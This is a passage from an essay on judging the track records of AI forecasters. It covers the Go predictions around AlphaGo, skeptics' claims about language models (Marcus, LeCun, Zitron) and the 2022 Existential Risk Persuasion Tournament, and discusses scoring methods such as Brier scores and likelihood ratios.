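Coulom's guess also changed as it was repeated. Big Think reported that "experts" predicted computer dominance in Go was at least ten years away. But the guess came from one programmer, who had said "maybe" ten years and had been reluctant to predict anything. Anyone who collects the later version will record a hedged guess as a confident consensus.

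Some real experts did make large errors. David Levy, a specialist in computer games, admitted one in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* a month before the Lee match. For years he had said that a Go program would reach world-champion level in about 2035. By his own account, his record is otherwise excellent. In 1968 he bet £500 that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years, and he won. He later predicted that a program would first beat a reigning chess champion in 1997, and he correctly said that no Go program would win a match against a professional by 1994.

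Hut, Coulom and Levy don't appear to have been risk skeptics. They were answering a question about Go, and their answers don't reveal what they thought about catastrophe. A record of their views on AI risk may exist, but without one, nobody can count their errors against the skeptical side of that debate.

### Whether AlphaGo was ahead of the trend

The day before the Lee match, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage (2016) questioned in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* how surprising AlphaGo was. He knew of no rigorous survey behind the claim that experts had expected Go to take another decade, and he suspected that people making the claim had cherry-picked their experts. In early 2015 he had asked Michael Bowling, who had helped develop an AI that essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most. At about the same time, according to another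 researcher, a gathering of game-AI experts generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

Google then made that effort. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, while Facebook had one or two on its rival program. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program was known to have used. The extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, it would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone or Zen, and possibly no stronger than the newest Zen, which was also starting to use neural networks.

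Brundage concluded that, judging by reported performance, AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule. He thought it was not obvious whether it was ahead of a trend that accounts for hardware, data and effort. As an illustration, if the win would have come in 2020 without Google's push, Coulom's error would shrink from eight years to four and Levy's from 19 to 15. Hut's would shrink only from 81 to 77, so this defense barely helps him.

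It also resembles the excuses Tetlock's experts made, and a grader who accepts it from Coulom has to accept it from an enthusiast whose project ran out of money. Someone who predicts a date is implicitly guessing how hard people will try. Levy acknowledged this when he said he had failed to allow for Hassabis deciding to take on Go.

Brundage had a stake in the answer because he had said publicly, well before the Fan Hui result, that Coulom was too pessimistic. But he also risked being wrong himself by writing that AlphaGo had a very good chance of beating Lee, partly because extending DeepMind's figures on hardware and playing strength suggested that more thinking time might be enough. He continued to grade his own forecasts in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018).

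Brundage recommends extrapolating from data over trusting intuition. He cites Hiroshi Yamashita, who in 2011 extrapolated the trend in playing strength and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was only one year off. But Brundage adds that progress then slowed, so Yamashita would probably have moved his date back if he had repeated the exercise in early 2015. Yamashita's accuracy therefore depended partly on when he made the forecast.

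### What advocates expected

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which did much to make AI risk a respectable subject, also contains a Go forecast. Bostrom noted that programs had been gaining about one dan a year, and wrote that if this continued they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Coulom made the same guess that year, with the same error. Bostrom hedged with an "if" and Coulom by saying that he disliked predictions, so if hedging excuses one of them, it should also excuse the other.

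Yudkowsky did worse on the Lee match, if his memory is right. He has recalled that superforecasters, people with a proven record in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave AlphaGo about a 20 percent chance, and that he sided with them and bet against AlphaGo, which won. A 20 percent forecast therefore gets a Brier score of 0.64. Shortly before the match, two public forecasting sites put AlphaGo's chance at about 65 percent, which scores 0.12. When someone pointed this out, Yudkowsky replied that the sites included many ordinary users and that he remembered the superforecasters' estimate being lower.

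His comments during the match have a mixed record. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016), he says he tweeted that a narrow 3–2 result would surprise him most, and the match was not that close. While AlphaGo was ahead, he also argued that people who thought they could spot its mistakes were probably wrong. AlphaGo then made some strange moves and lost the fourth game. Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss at least partly invalidated the essay, and suggested that AlphaGo was "superhuman with bugs."

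Yudkowsky also used the match against two opponents. The computer scientist Andrew Ng had compared worrying about the outcome of AGI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Yudkowsky joked that Mars had gone from its first settler to overpopulation in five months. But he quotes no forecast about Go from Ng, so the joke doesn't add a failed prediction to Ng's record. Yudkowsky also claimed that AlphaGo fit his side of the 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, because one company with a big insight had leapt ahead of everyone else. Brundage's figures for staff and hardware make that less clear. People on both sides accept that AlphaGo won, but their views of what the win showed about Hanson still depend on whom they already believed.

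Hassabis had the clearest success, having committed years of DeepMind's work to solving Go. He deserves credit, although he could see how AlphaGo was improving and could help make his own forecast come true. Yudkowsky was also forecasting the results of his own project in 2001, when he expected his small team to build a transhuman AI, so a standard that counts that failure must also count Hassabis's success.

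### What the case can bear

Go is good evidence that confident predictions of a long delay can fail badly, even when the reasons for them are sound. Hut and Fotland were right that Deep Blue's methods would not work for Go. Hut's mistake was inferring "a hundred years" from "no known method works," which assumed nobody would find a better method for a very long time. People who now say an ability is many decades away because present techniques can't produce it could be making the same mistake, and should at least widen their range of dates.

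The Go example is much weaker evidence about risk skeptics as a group. Among the people discussed here who underestimated how soon computers would master Go or bet against AlphaGo, only Bostrom and Yudkowsky had well-documented views on AI risk at the time, and both are advocates. That doesn't show that advocates forecast worse, because two people are far too few and most of the others never said where they stood. But a leading advocate and a leading Go programmer both predicted about ten years, so the error can't help a reader choose between the two camps.

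The example is also famous because the prediction failed. Tromp and Levy also doubted computer Go, but hardly anyone mentions Tromp's winning bet or Levy's correct forecast for 1994.

Finally, a forecast about Go concerns AI's capability rather than its danger. Le Roux (2016) reported for AFP in *Rise of the Machines* that experts saw AlphaGo's victory as a reason to keep AI under human control, since progress was faster than widely thought. But faster progress doesn't show that powerful systems would be hard to control, and many risk skeptics disagree with advocates on that point. The link between Go and general intelligence also proved weaker than it had seemed. In 1997 the New York Times reporter expected a computer champion to be a sign that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing." He took that back in 2016, quoting the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's observation that AlphaGo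 could not play a similar game with different rules.

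## Grading skeptics' predictions about language models

Most of the people who misjudged computer Go were not involved in the argument about AI risk, but some of the best-known skeptics of language models are involved in it. A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. Since 2019, skeptics have regularly had a new model in OpenAI's GPT series to criticize. Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun argued that these models lacked a grasp of the physical world and that bigger ones would not acquire it from text alone. Ed Zitron, a popular critic of the technology industry, said language models had almost stopped improving. These predictions are harder to grade than predictions about Go matches, because people disagree about how to tell whether a program understands anything.

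### From a quotation to a grade

A grader can work through five steps.

1. Copy the exact claim, with its date and its hedges.
2. Separate "this model fails" from "this kind of model will never succeed."
3. Fix a test before looking at any results.
4. Give the test to a current model.
5. Write down what someone who believed the opposite would have expected.

Separating descriptions of current programs from predictions about future ones matters because skeptics often make both claims together. "GPT-2 can't add two trophies and one trophy" describes a single program, and later progress can't make it false. "Programs like GPT-2 will never learn to add" is a prediction, and one success refutes it. Opponents tend to quote the description as if it were the prediction, and skeptics whose prediction looks wrong tend to defend only the description.

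Setting a test for a skeptic's prediction includes deciding which systems count as the kind of model the skeptic described. Many current systems let a language model run computer code and check the results. If the skeptic said that text prediction alone would fail, the grader needs to decide in advance whether such a system's success can prove the skeptic wrong.

The fifth step removes predictions that everyone shared, because they barely help a reader decide whom to trust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skeptic is 99 percent sure the next model will make some silly mistakes and an enthusiast is 97 percent sure. If the model makes such mistakes, the odds in the skeptic's favor rise by a factor of only 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02.

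### Marcus's questions, asked again

In January 2020 Marcus published a set of unfinished sentences and GPT-2's attempts to complete them. GPT-2 gave five as the total when one trophy was added to two on a table, and wrote that a person who grew up in Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. Marcus called GPT-2 a huge experiment in learning language from data without built-in structure, and concluded that "so far it has failed." He said this was a clear sign that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

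GPT-3 came out later that year and fixed many of these problems. In August, Marcus and his collaborator Ernest Davis published a new set of its failures in MIT Technology Review. In one story that GPT-3 completed, a person added a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, drank it and died. In another, a lawyer with stained trousers went to court in a bathing suit.

Scott Alexander gave many of the same prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 in 2022 and reported the results in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. The newer model got between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the grader is. It counted the trophies correctly and said the person from Mykonos spoke Greek, but it lost track of a set of keys left in a pub. Alexander gave it 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, including half a point for an answer in which the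 lawyer still wore the bathing suit but now knew that it was inappropriate. Its total was between 9.5 and 11.5 out of 15.

Alexander also asked a similar question alongside each original, to check that OpenAI had not simply trained the model on Marcus's examples. He was less careful about rephrasing. When the model failed the question about the keys, he reworded it in an explicit question-and-answer format, and the model succeeded. Rephrasing helps show what a model can do, but it gives the model a second attempt. He left these retries out of his totals.

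Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* with a more serious problem, which Davis had found. Alexander had tested only the questions that the older model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that the newer one had started getting wrong. This matters when answers are partly random. A model with a 60 percent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly will fail about 40 of them. If the same model tries those 40 again, it will get about 24 right, which looks like a great improvement, but retesting the other 60 would turn up about 24 new mistakes. Davis reran all the questions from the article and found fewer absurd answers and some corrections, but also some new mistakes, and a much smaller gain than Alexander's six examples had suggested.

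Marcus and Davis's sample was limited too. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so they tried about 150 examples through someone who had it and posted them all online. Marcus admitted that such testing could produce a pretty good hunch but that no single example was sure to hold up.

Marcus correctly said that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed these 15 prompts, so the prompts should not be recorded as 15 failed predictions. The reruns weaken the inference he drew from those failures, because a mistake that the next model no longer makes is poor evidence of a permanent limit. Alexander wrote that Marcus could still be right that GPT models lack something essential, but that none of the examples showed what it was.

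### What can be tested in Marcus's defense

Marcus replied that later models had fixed some of the examples but none of the general faults. He listed six: errors in biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, losing track of objects and people, and non sequiturs. He thought the newer models did better because they had absorbed more examples of how people use words, but that they still had no model of the world those words describe.

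He offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of reasoning failures within a day if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access to GPT-4 and it was basically the same design with more data. Alexander declined in a second post on Astral Codex Ten because he also expected them to find many failures. The offer was specific and had a deadline, but it fails the fifth step because both sides expected the same result.

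Alexander and Marcus's real disagreement was about where the improvement would end. Alexander pointed out that GPT-2 had about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and GPT-3 about 100 billion, and that the larger model reasoned noticeably better. He put the equivalent figure for the human brain at very roughly 100 trillion, an estimate he called irresponsible to give. He could not see how two failures at a small fraction of that size ruled out success at full size. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73 percent to GPT-3's 63 percent. Nobody concludes from a child's mistakes that she lacks the part of the brain that models the world, so he thought similar mistakes by GPT-3 did not prove that it lacked such a part either. One child is a very small sample, and children may go wrong for different reasons than language models do. Alexander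 said he was close to 50-50 on whether scale would be enough.

Among other probabilities, Alexander gave a 97 percent chance that before 2030 there would be a language model that Marcus would admit was significantly better than those of 2022. He gave a 66 percent chance that by then a model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and suggested beating a ten-year-old as a possible test. The second forecast could help show whose view was more accurate. If Marcus's view implied a 10 percent chance (an invented figure, since he gave none), a model that passed would multiply the odds in Alexander's favor by 6.6, and reaching 2030 without one would multiply them by about 0.4.

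Marcus's defense contains several kinds of claims, and some have held up better than others. His claim that reliability would remain a problem is testable and still holds in 2026. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, describes asking two of that year's leading chatbots to check his work. ChatGPT found real errors but also reported jokes as mistakes. It also misread some of Zitron's posts when Luu asked it to find predictions in them. Still, he says that such fact checks were nearly useless a year earlier and are now halfway decent. He also describes models building a piece of specialist software with minutes of human attention, and he thinks it would once have cost more than a million dollars. Someone who read only Marcus's warnings about unreliability would not have expected that.

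The six faults can be tested too, but the test needs new questions, because those from 2020 have been public for years and may well be in the training data. A fair test would give current models and a group of people new variants of all 150 or so posted examples, including the ones GPT-3 got right. If the models matched the adults in all six categories, Marcus's claim that the faults persist would be wrong. If they beat a ten-year-old but not the adults, Alexander's 66 percent forecast would have come true, but Marcus's claim would still have some merit.

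Marcus's claim that language models have no model of the world is harder to grade because he did not tie it to a particular score. He said he could retire if language models ever stopped being inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world, but he exempted models combined with symbolic systems, meaning software that follows explicit rules. If the exemption covers any model that can run code, his claim may never be tested, but a narrower reading may hold him to something he did not say. Until he and his critics agree on which systems qualify, this part of his defense should count neither for nor against him.

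### A table and an exam

LeCun made a bolder claim in a January 2022 interview. He said that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000," would never learn that when you push a table, an object resting on it moves too. He reasoned that no text explains this, even though everyone knows it.

This prediction that a kind of model will never succeed is easy to test. OpenAI's chatbots were answering the question correctly by 2023. Because LeCun's example became famous, a careful grader would use a variant, such as a cup on a tray or a suitcase on a cart, but current models answer those correctly too. LeCun could say that his claim was about text and does not apply to newer models, which also learn from images. That defense does not cover models that learned only from text. It also weakens the example, which was striking because the task was supposed to be obviously hopeless.

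LeCun's specific prediction failed, and he had stated it with complete confidence. He still holds his broader position that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, which nobody can grade yet. The failed prediction should make readers more cautious about his reasons for that position, because he used the table example to illustrate what models can't learn from text.

After ChatGPT earned a D on one of his midterm exams, the economist Bryan Caplan bet in January 2023 that no AI would be getting A's on his exams by early 2029. He made the bet with Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize. GPT-4 came out that March and got an A on the midterm. Caplan wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that GPT-4 was the wolf. The A did not settle the bet, which covered several exams.

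Caplan wrote and graded the exam himself, so he could not easily blame a biased test. He had won a long series of public bets, which was a good reason to take his doubts seriously in January 2023, but his six-year forecast turned out to be wrong within about two months.

### How seven out of seven became 3.25

In March 2024 Marcus posted seven short predictions for the year. At the end of the year, he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money," with a possible caveat for o3, a model that OpenAI had announced in December but not released. He later asked Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where AI risk is a central topic, to criticize the list. Habryka asked whether each prediction or its opposite better described what had happened, and gave Marcus 3.25 out of 7.

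| Prediction for 2024 | Habryka's score | What the grade depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 | Habryka counted more than 20 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | whether new "reasoning" models count |
| Price wars | 1 | how much price-cutting makes a war |
| Very little moat for anyone | 0.8 | whether the leading companies kept their lead |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | not in dispute |
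| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | whether trying a product counts as adopting it |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 | whether chipmakers count |

(A moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy, and hallucinations are statements that a model makes up.)

Disagreement about events explains very little of the gap between the two scores. Both men knew that OpenAI had not released a GPT-5 in 2024 but had introduced o1 and o3, models trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. Habryka considered these the biggest advance in years, so he judged "no massive advance" plainly false. Marcus answered that he had named GPT-5 as an explicit yardstick when practically everyone thought it was imminent, and that he deserved credit for making a risky prediction.

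Marcus had a point when he called his prediction risky. In January 2024, the chance of a GPT-5 before 2025 stood at 76 percent on one prediction market. A forecaster who had adopted that figure would have a Brier score of 0.58, much worse than a coin toss. But Marcus's wording also covered a disappointing GPT-5, so he could have claimed success even if the model had come out, as long as it had not impressed him.

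The item on profits shows the same problem. Habryka counted Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies and was making enormous profits. Marcus said he had meant the companies that build models, and at least one reader who disagreed with him on other items thought that was obvious. If a grader accepts his reading, gives full credit, and adds half a point for GPT-5, the total rises from 3.25 to 4.65. Adding another half point for corporate adoption raises it to 5.15. Habryka said a score of 4 would not be crazy, but 5 would be a serious stretch.

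Inverting a prediction is useful because it makes the grader consider what failure would have looked like, but it is biased against narrow ranges. The opposite of "7 to 10 models" is "fewer than 7 or more than 10," which covers far more outcomes. Marcus would have won that point by saying "at least seven." He complained that his number had seemed high to people when he gave it. Another participant replied that people who followed chip production already expected dozens of such models by mid-2023. Marcus probably anticipated the growth better than the people he was talking to but less well than the people Habryka was talking to, and a score out of seven doesn't show this.

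Marcus admitted some errors in his self-review. He wrote that he had been "flat out wrong" about investors, because he had doubted that OpenAI would get another large funding round and it then raised one at a valuation of more than $150 billion. He also said that his forecast of a year of disillusionment with AI was overstated. But he scored the vague predictions himself, and he naturally read each one in the sense he had intended.

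AI enthusiasts have the same difficulty. In *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI*, Miessler had a chatbot grade his statements about AI. It began with ten grading categories. Readers noticed that seven were "flavors of being right," and the next version used five.

### Luu's review of Zitron

Zitron runs a public relations firm, hosts a podcast and writes a newsletter with more than 80,000 subscribers. In the newsletter, he argues that AI is a financial bubble and that its products have little use. Luu became curious about Zitron's record in 2026 after seeing a Reddit post that mocked his failed predictions. Luu suspected that the post's author, writing in a forum for people who want AI to speed up, might have picked the worst ones.

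To get around this, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking specifically for right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He dropped predictions that he thought ChatGPT had misunderstood, that no evidence could refute, or that were bound to come true. He then graded those whose outcomes were known and concluded that Zitron had been wrong about roughly everything and that Zitron's reasoning was usually wrong too.

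Luu examines in detail Zitron's November 2024 claims that Meta was "kind of a dying company" and that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22 percent in 2025, to $201 billion, and another 30 percent in the first half of 2026. Google's parent company and Microsoft also grew by double-digit percentages. Luu allows that a company can be dying without having died yet, but he finds no sign of that in these figures.

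Other misses are simpler. Zitron wrote that Google's target of 500 million Gemini users was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should have been fired, but the chatbot reached 750 million. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces two more of Luu's examples. Zitron thought it implausible that the coding company Cursor could sell for even $10 billion, but it sold for $60 billion. He also said the AI bubble would pop no later than the second quarter of 2026, but that quarter ended without the collapse he had described.

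Zitron's claims about capability are closest to Marcus's and LeCun's. A Hacker News user called simianwords collected several from 2024, including the statement that Zitron saw "no signs" that the design behind current language models could do significantly more than it already did. The user is openly hostile, but the quotations are specific. Some are hedged with "I believe" or "I see no signs," and a fair grader should copy those words too. Even with the hedges, the predictions were wrong, because the models went on to do a great deal more. Zitron has also denied that this happened. Luu quotes him as saying in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year before. He argued that they had stalled in an interview with The Guardian that month, according to in.gr's Greek report *«Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη είναι φούσκα»* (2026).

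Luu declares his biases. He says he has never been strongly for or against the idea of rapid AI progress. He does not work for an AI company or one that mainly supplies them, and he owns their shares only through index funds, along with some investments in start-ups. He once failed an interview at an AI lab. He had earlier written that people underestimated how many jobs AI could take over, but he had also published a long review of well-known futurists' predictions and found nearly all of the predictions wrong. By Luu's count, Ray Kurzweil got 7 percent of one set of predictions right, while Kurzweil's admirers claim 86 percent. In another review, however, Luu called the programmer Steve Yegge's forecasts from 2004 a pretty good set.

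That record makes it hard to dismiss him as an AI promoter. His method still has weaknesses, some of which he admits. He says he wrote the review after four hours' sleep and that it almost certainly contains errors. He finds Zitron's prose so exhausting that he worries about getting careless, and he had to correct one entry after publication because he had probably mistaken which model Zitron meant. His contempt for Zitron is also plain on nearly every page, which is a reason to have someone else grade the predictions too.

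How the sample was chosen is a bigger concern. Luu took the names for his study of futurists from an independent list on Wikipedia, but he chose Zitron after seeing people make fun of Zitron's failures. ChatGPT then chose the predictions, and it may have favored those people had argued about most, which would tend to be the embarrassing ones. The results are good evidence that Zitron made several bad predictions with great certainty, but not of how often his predictions are right.

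Zitron also lost at least one point to Luu's exclusions. The Reddit post had accused him of predicting that OpenAI would collapse within one or two years, but Luu found that he had said it would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu excluded the prediction because an unprofitable company has few other options. Such easy predictions can distort a score. If a forecaster makes 5 badly wrong predictions with near certainty and 95 trivial ones that come true, the average Brier score is about 0.05, which looks excellent. But a grader who excludes easy hits should also exclude easy misses.

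Zitron does not appear to have replied to Luu directly. When Vanity Fair asked him about predictions that had gone wrong since 2024, he said he had learned a lot in those two years, according to Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*. Nick Heer, who wrote the piece, was unimpressed because Luu's examples of failed predictions run until November 2025. Zitron's admirers say he is early, not wrong. The experts Tetlock studied used the same defense, but it doesn't work for a claim that models had stopped improving, because they were still improving at the time.

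After November 2025, Luu found that most of Zitron's further predictions either could not be proved wrong or had not yet come due. Zitron has criticized his opponents for the same habit. In IT Brew's *‘Complete hogwash’*, he dismisses the industry's promised date for profits, around 2030, as "just far enough off that it's going to be impossible to check." The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to his prediction that a bubble will burst at some unstated time.

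His economic case could still prove more accurate than his forecasts. He estimates that the companies renting out AI computing power need at least $200 billion a year in revenue to justify what they are building. A reader quoted by Tsai argues that customers will move to cheaper models and that too many data centers could cause an economic crisis. Both remain possible. But these are claims about money, and the technology can keep improving even if its investors take losses.

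Heer also objects that the media should quote better-qualified and more careful skeptics instead of people like Zitron. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who says such people become prominent because audiences reward positions that leave no room for doubt. If Zalewski is right, the most famous people on every side will be more overconfident than their allies, which is another reason not to choose forecasters by fame.

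### What skeptics got right

Marcus's clearest success came against Elon Musk. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would "probably" be smarter than any individual person by around the end of 2025. Marcus opened his list of 25 predictions for 2025 by correctly saying, with high confidence, that there would be no artificial general intelligence that year. Musk's "probably" implies a probability of at least 50 percent, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 or more, while someone who gave the event a 5 percent chance would score 0.0025.

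The success deserves a little credit. Few people expected AGI in 2025, even among advocates, so Marcus beat an unusually aggressive forecast. Several of his other high-confidence predictions were even safer. He said that hallucinations and "reasoning flubs" would continue, and a single example of either is enough to prove him right.

His predictions about money and work are more impressive because prominent people in the industry expected something else. He forecast that profits from AI models would be modest or nonexistent in 2025. OpenAI lost $38.5 billion that year on revenue of about $13 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'GenAI Doesn't Work'*. He also said that AI would replace less than 10 percent of the workforce, and probably less than 5 percent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since said that the industry was roughly right about the technology and "pretty wrong on the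 social and economic implications," according to Reason's *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True* (2026). In the same article, the economist David Autor suggests that AI executives may have noticed the labor market changing more slowly than they expected. He says they may also have realized that it was bad business to advertise a product that would destroy the economy, so Altman's admission may be partly a business decision.

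Marcus again did worse on predictions about investors. He said with medium confidence that 2025 "could well be" the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. By 2026 people were discussing whether OpenAI could go public at $1 trillion, more than six times its value in the 2024 round. A strict collector might mark the item as disputed, because "could well be" would let him deny making a prediction.

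Some skeptics dislike forecasting. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer says he will consider evidence of what AI is doing now but not speculation about what it will do. He offered Alexander a three-year bet anyway, complaining that nothing else gets people to take skepticism seriously. The offer is to his credit because it lets other people grade his prediction.

Marcus has risked being proved wrong more than most. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027, including writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-quality scientific discoveries. He also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. The main bet is still open. Its list of tasks is much more precise than "no massive advance," although the two men will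 still need judges to decide what counts as a Pulitzer-quality book.

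## Comparing skeptics, optimists and advocates on the same questions

Marcus, LeCun, Zitron and Yudkowsky each chose what to make predictions about. Anyone who grades them separately ends up comparing a forecast about chatbots with one about nanotechnology, and can't tell whether one person forecasts better or just picked easier subjects. Giving people on every side the same questions, chosen before anyone knows the answers, is fairer.

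Asking skeptics, optimists and advocates the same questions removes most of the selection in which answers get judged. Every answer goes on the record, so readers can see what a critic has left out, and people gain nothing by keeping quiet. A hard question lowers everyone's score, so the gap between two scores is informative even when both are very poor. The wording is also the same for everyone, so a grader can't read an ally's remark more generously than an opponent's.

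Some selection remains, because somebody has to write the questions and invite the participants. People can also quote only the questions their own side did well on.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest contest of this kind is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams and wrote out the reasons for their forecasts, and the organizers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

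The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The organizers counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views despite months of argument.

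During the tournament, some participants gave less weight to people they thought had poor track records. One team's summary includes the argument that Yudkowsky deserved little weight because he was extremely confident and had a record of incorrect predictions. Another team wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had erred toward extreme optimism. A superforecaster who took part later recalled that many others suspected recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments.

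The tournament compares a more worried group with a less worried one, and these groups only roughly match risk advocates and skeptics. The experts' estimate of 3 percent is far closer to the superforecasters' figure than to Yudkowsky's. The experts were also not a random sample of their fields. About 42 percent had attended meetups for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. At least one participant also said the organizers had wrongly counted him as a superforecaster.

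By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had clear answers. The organizers' report, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened. Three were results on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. The fourth was AI's gold-medal performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students.

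| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected less progress than there was, and the superforecasters expected less than the experts on all four questions. On average, the experts had given the actual results a probability of 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. At least on these questions, the participants who dismissed recent progress as hype were wrong to do so.

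### How much the Olympiad result counts

An expert who gave the Olympiad gold an 8.6 percent chance gets a Brier score of 0.835 (0.914 squared), and a superforecaster who gave it 2.3 percent gets 0.955 (0.977 squared). A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. On this measure both groups did very badly, and the difference between them looks small.

A likelihood ratio makes the difference look larger. It compares the probability each group gave to what happened, which here is 8.6 divided by 2.3, or about 3.7. A reader who had thought either group equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress should, after the Olympiad, favor the experts by 3.7 to 1, a probability of about 79 percent.

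The two measures give conflicting results because the difference between small probabilities, such as 2 percent and 8 percent, barely changes the Brier score but has a large effect on the ratio. Both measures are legitimate, but supporters of the superforecasters will be tempted to quote the Brier score and supporters of the experts the ratio. A grader should therefore choose the measure, like the questions, before seeing the results.

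The four ratios in the table can't validly be multiplied together, because the results clearly aren't independent. Learning one of them would change what people expect of the others. All four depend on how quickly language models improved, and anyone who underestimated that would probably get all four wrong. Multiplying the ratios anyway would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, which would turn an even chance into more than 98 percent.

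Suppose, as an extreme case with invented numbers, that rapid improvement would produce all four results and slow improvement none, and that the experts gave rapid improvement a 25 percent chance and the superforecasters 8 percent. The four results together would then favor the experts by about 3 to 1, the same as any one of them alone. The true figure lies somewhere between that and 65 to 1, probably much nearer the low end, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how closely each group thought the results were linked.

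Another problem with the Olympiad question is that it was about when AI would win a gold medal. Such a question can be settled early only if the event happens early. If AI had fallen short in 2025, the question would have stayed open, and the superforecasters would have received no credit yet for their doubts. So "when" questions graded in an early round tend to favor whoever expected faster progress. The three benchmark questions don't have this bias because they were about how high scores would get.

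### AI questions or all questions

The experts' advantage disappears across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the difference between a median forecaster and a slightly above-average one. A gap that small could easily be due to chance.

On the climate questions, both superforecasters and experts expected green technology to improve faster than it did, but the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both AI and climate, the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters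 did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate.

So an advocate can cite the four AI questions to argue that the experts won, while a risk skeptic can cite all 38 questions to argue that it was a tie. The advocate has a reasonable argument because a forecaster's skill with hydrogen prices is of little use in deciding whom to trust about AI. The skeptic does too, because four closely related questions are a very small sample, and the organizers singled them out as surprising. Their summary compares accuracy across all the resolved questions but gives no separate score for the full set of AI questions, including any that turned out as expected.

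Another contest supports the narrower comparison. From 2021 to 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of scores on MATH and other benchmarks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the superforecasters, who worked through the company Hypermind, did so by the widest margin. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the public on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated, meaning their probabilities best matched how often things happened. The two contests are not entirely separate evidence, because both included MATH, but superforecasters do seem to have been too cautious about language models in those years.

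In the tournament, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

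The organizers also checked whether accurate forecasters held different views about the long run. They sorted participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared how likely each group thought various catastrophes were by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The more accurate forecasters were about as worried about AI as the others.

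Part of the explanation may be that worried and unworried people gave similar answers about the near future. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. If two people expect the same things by 2025, events up to then can't show which of them is right about 2100.

### What earlier surveys found

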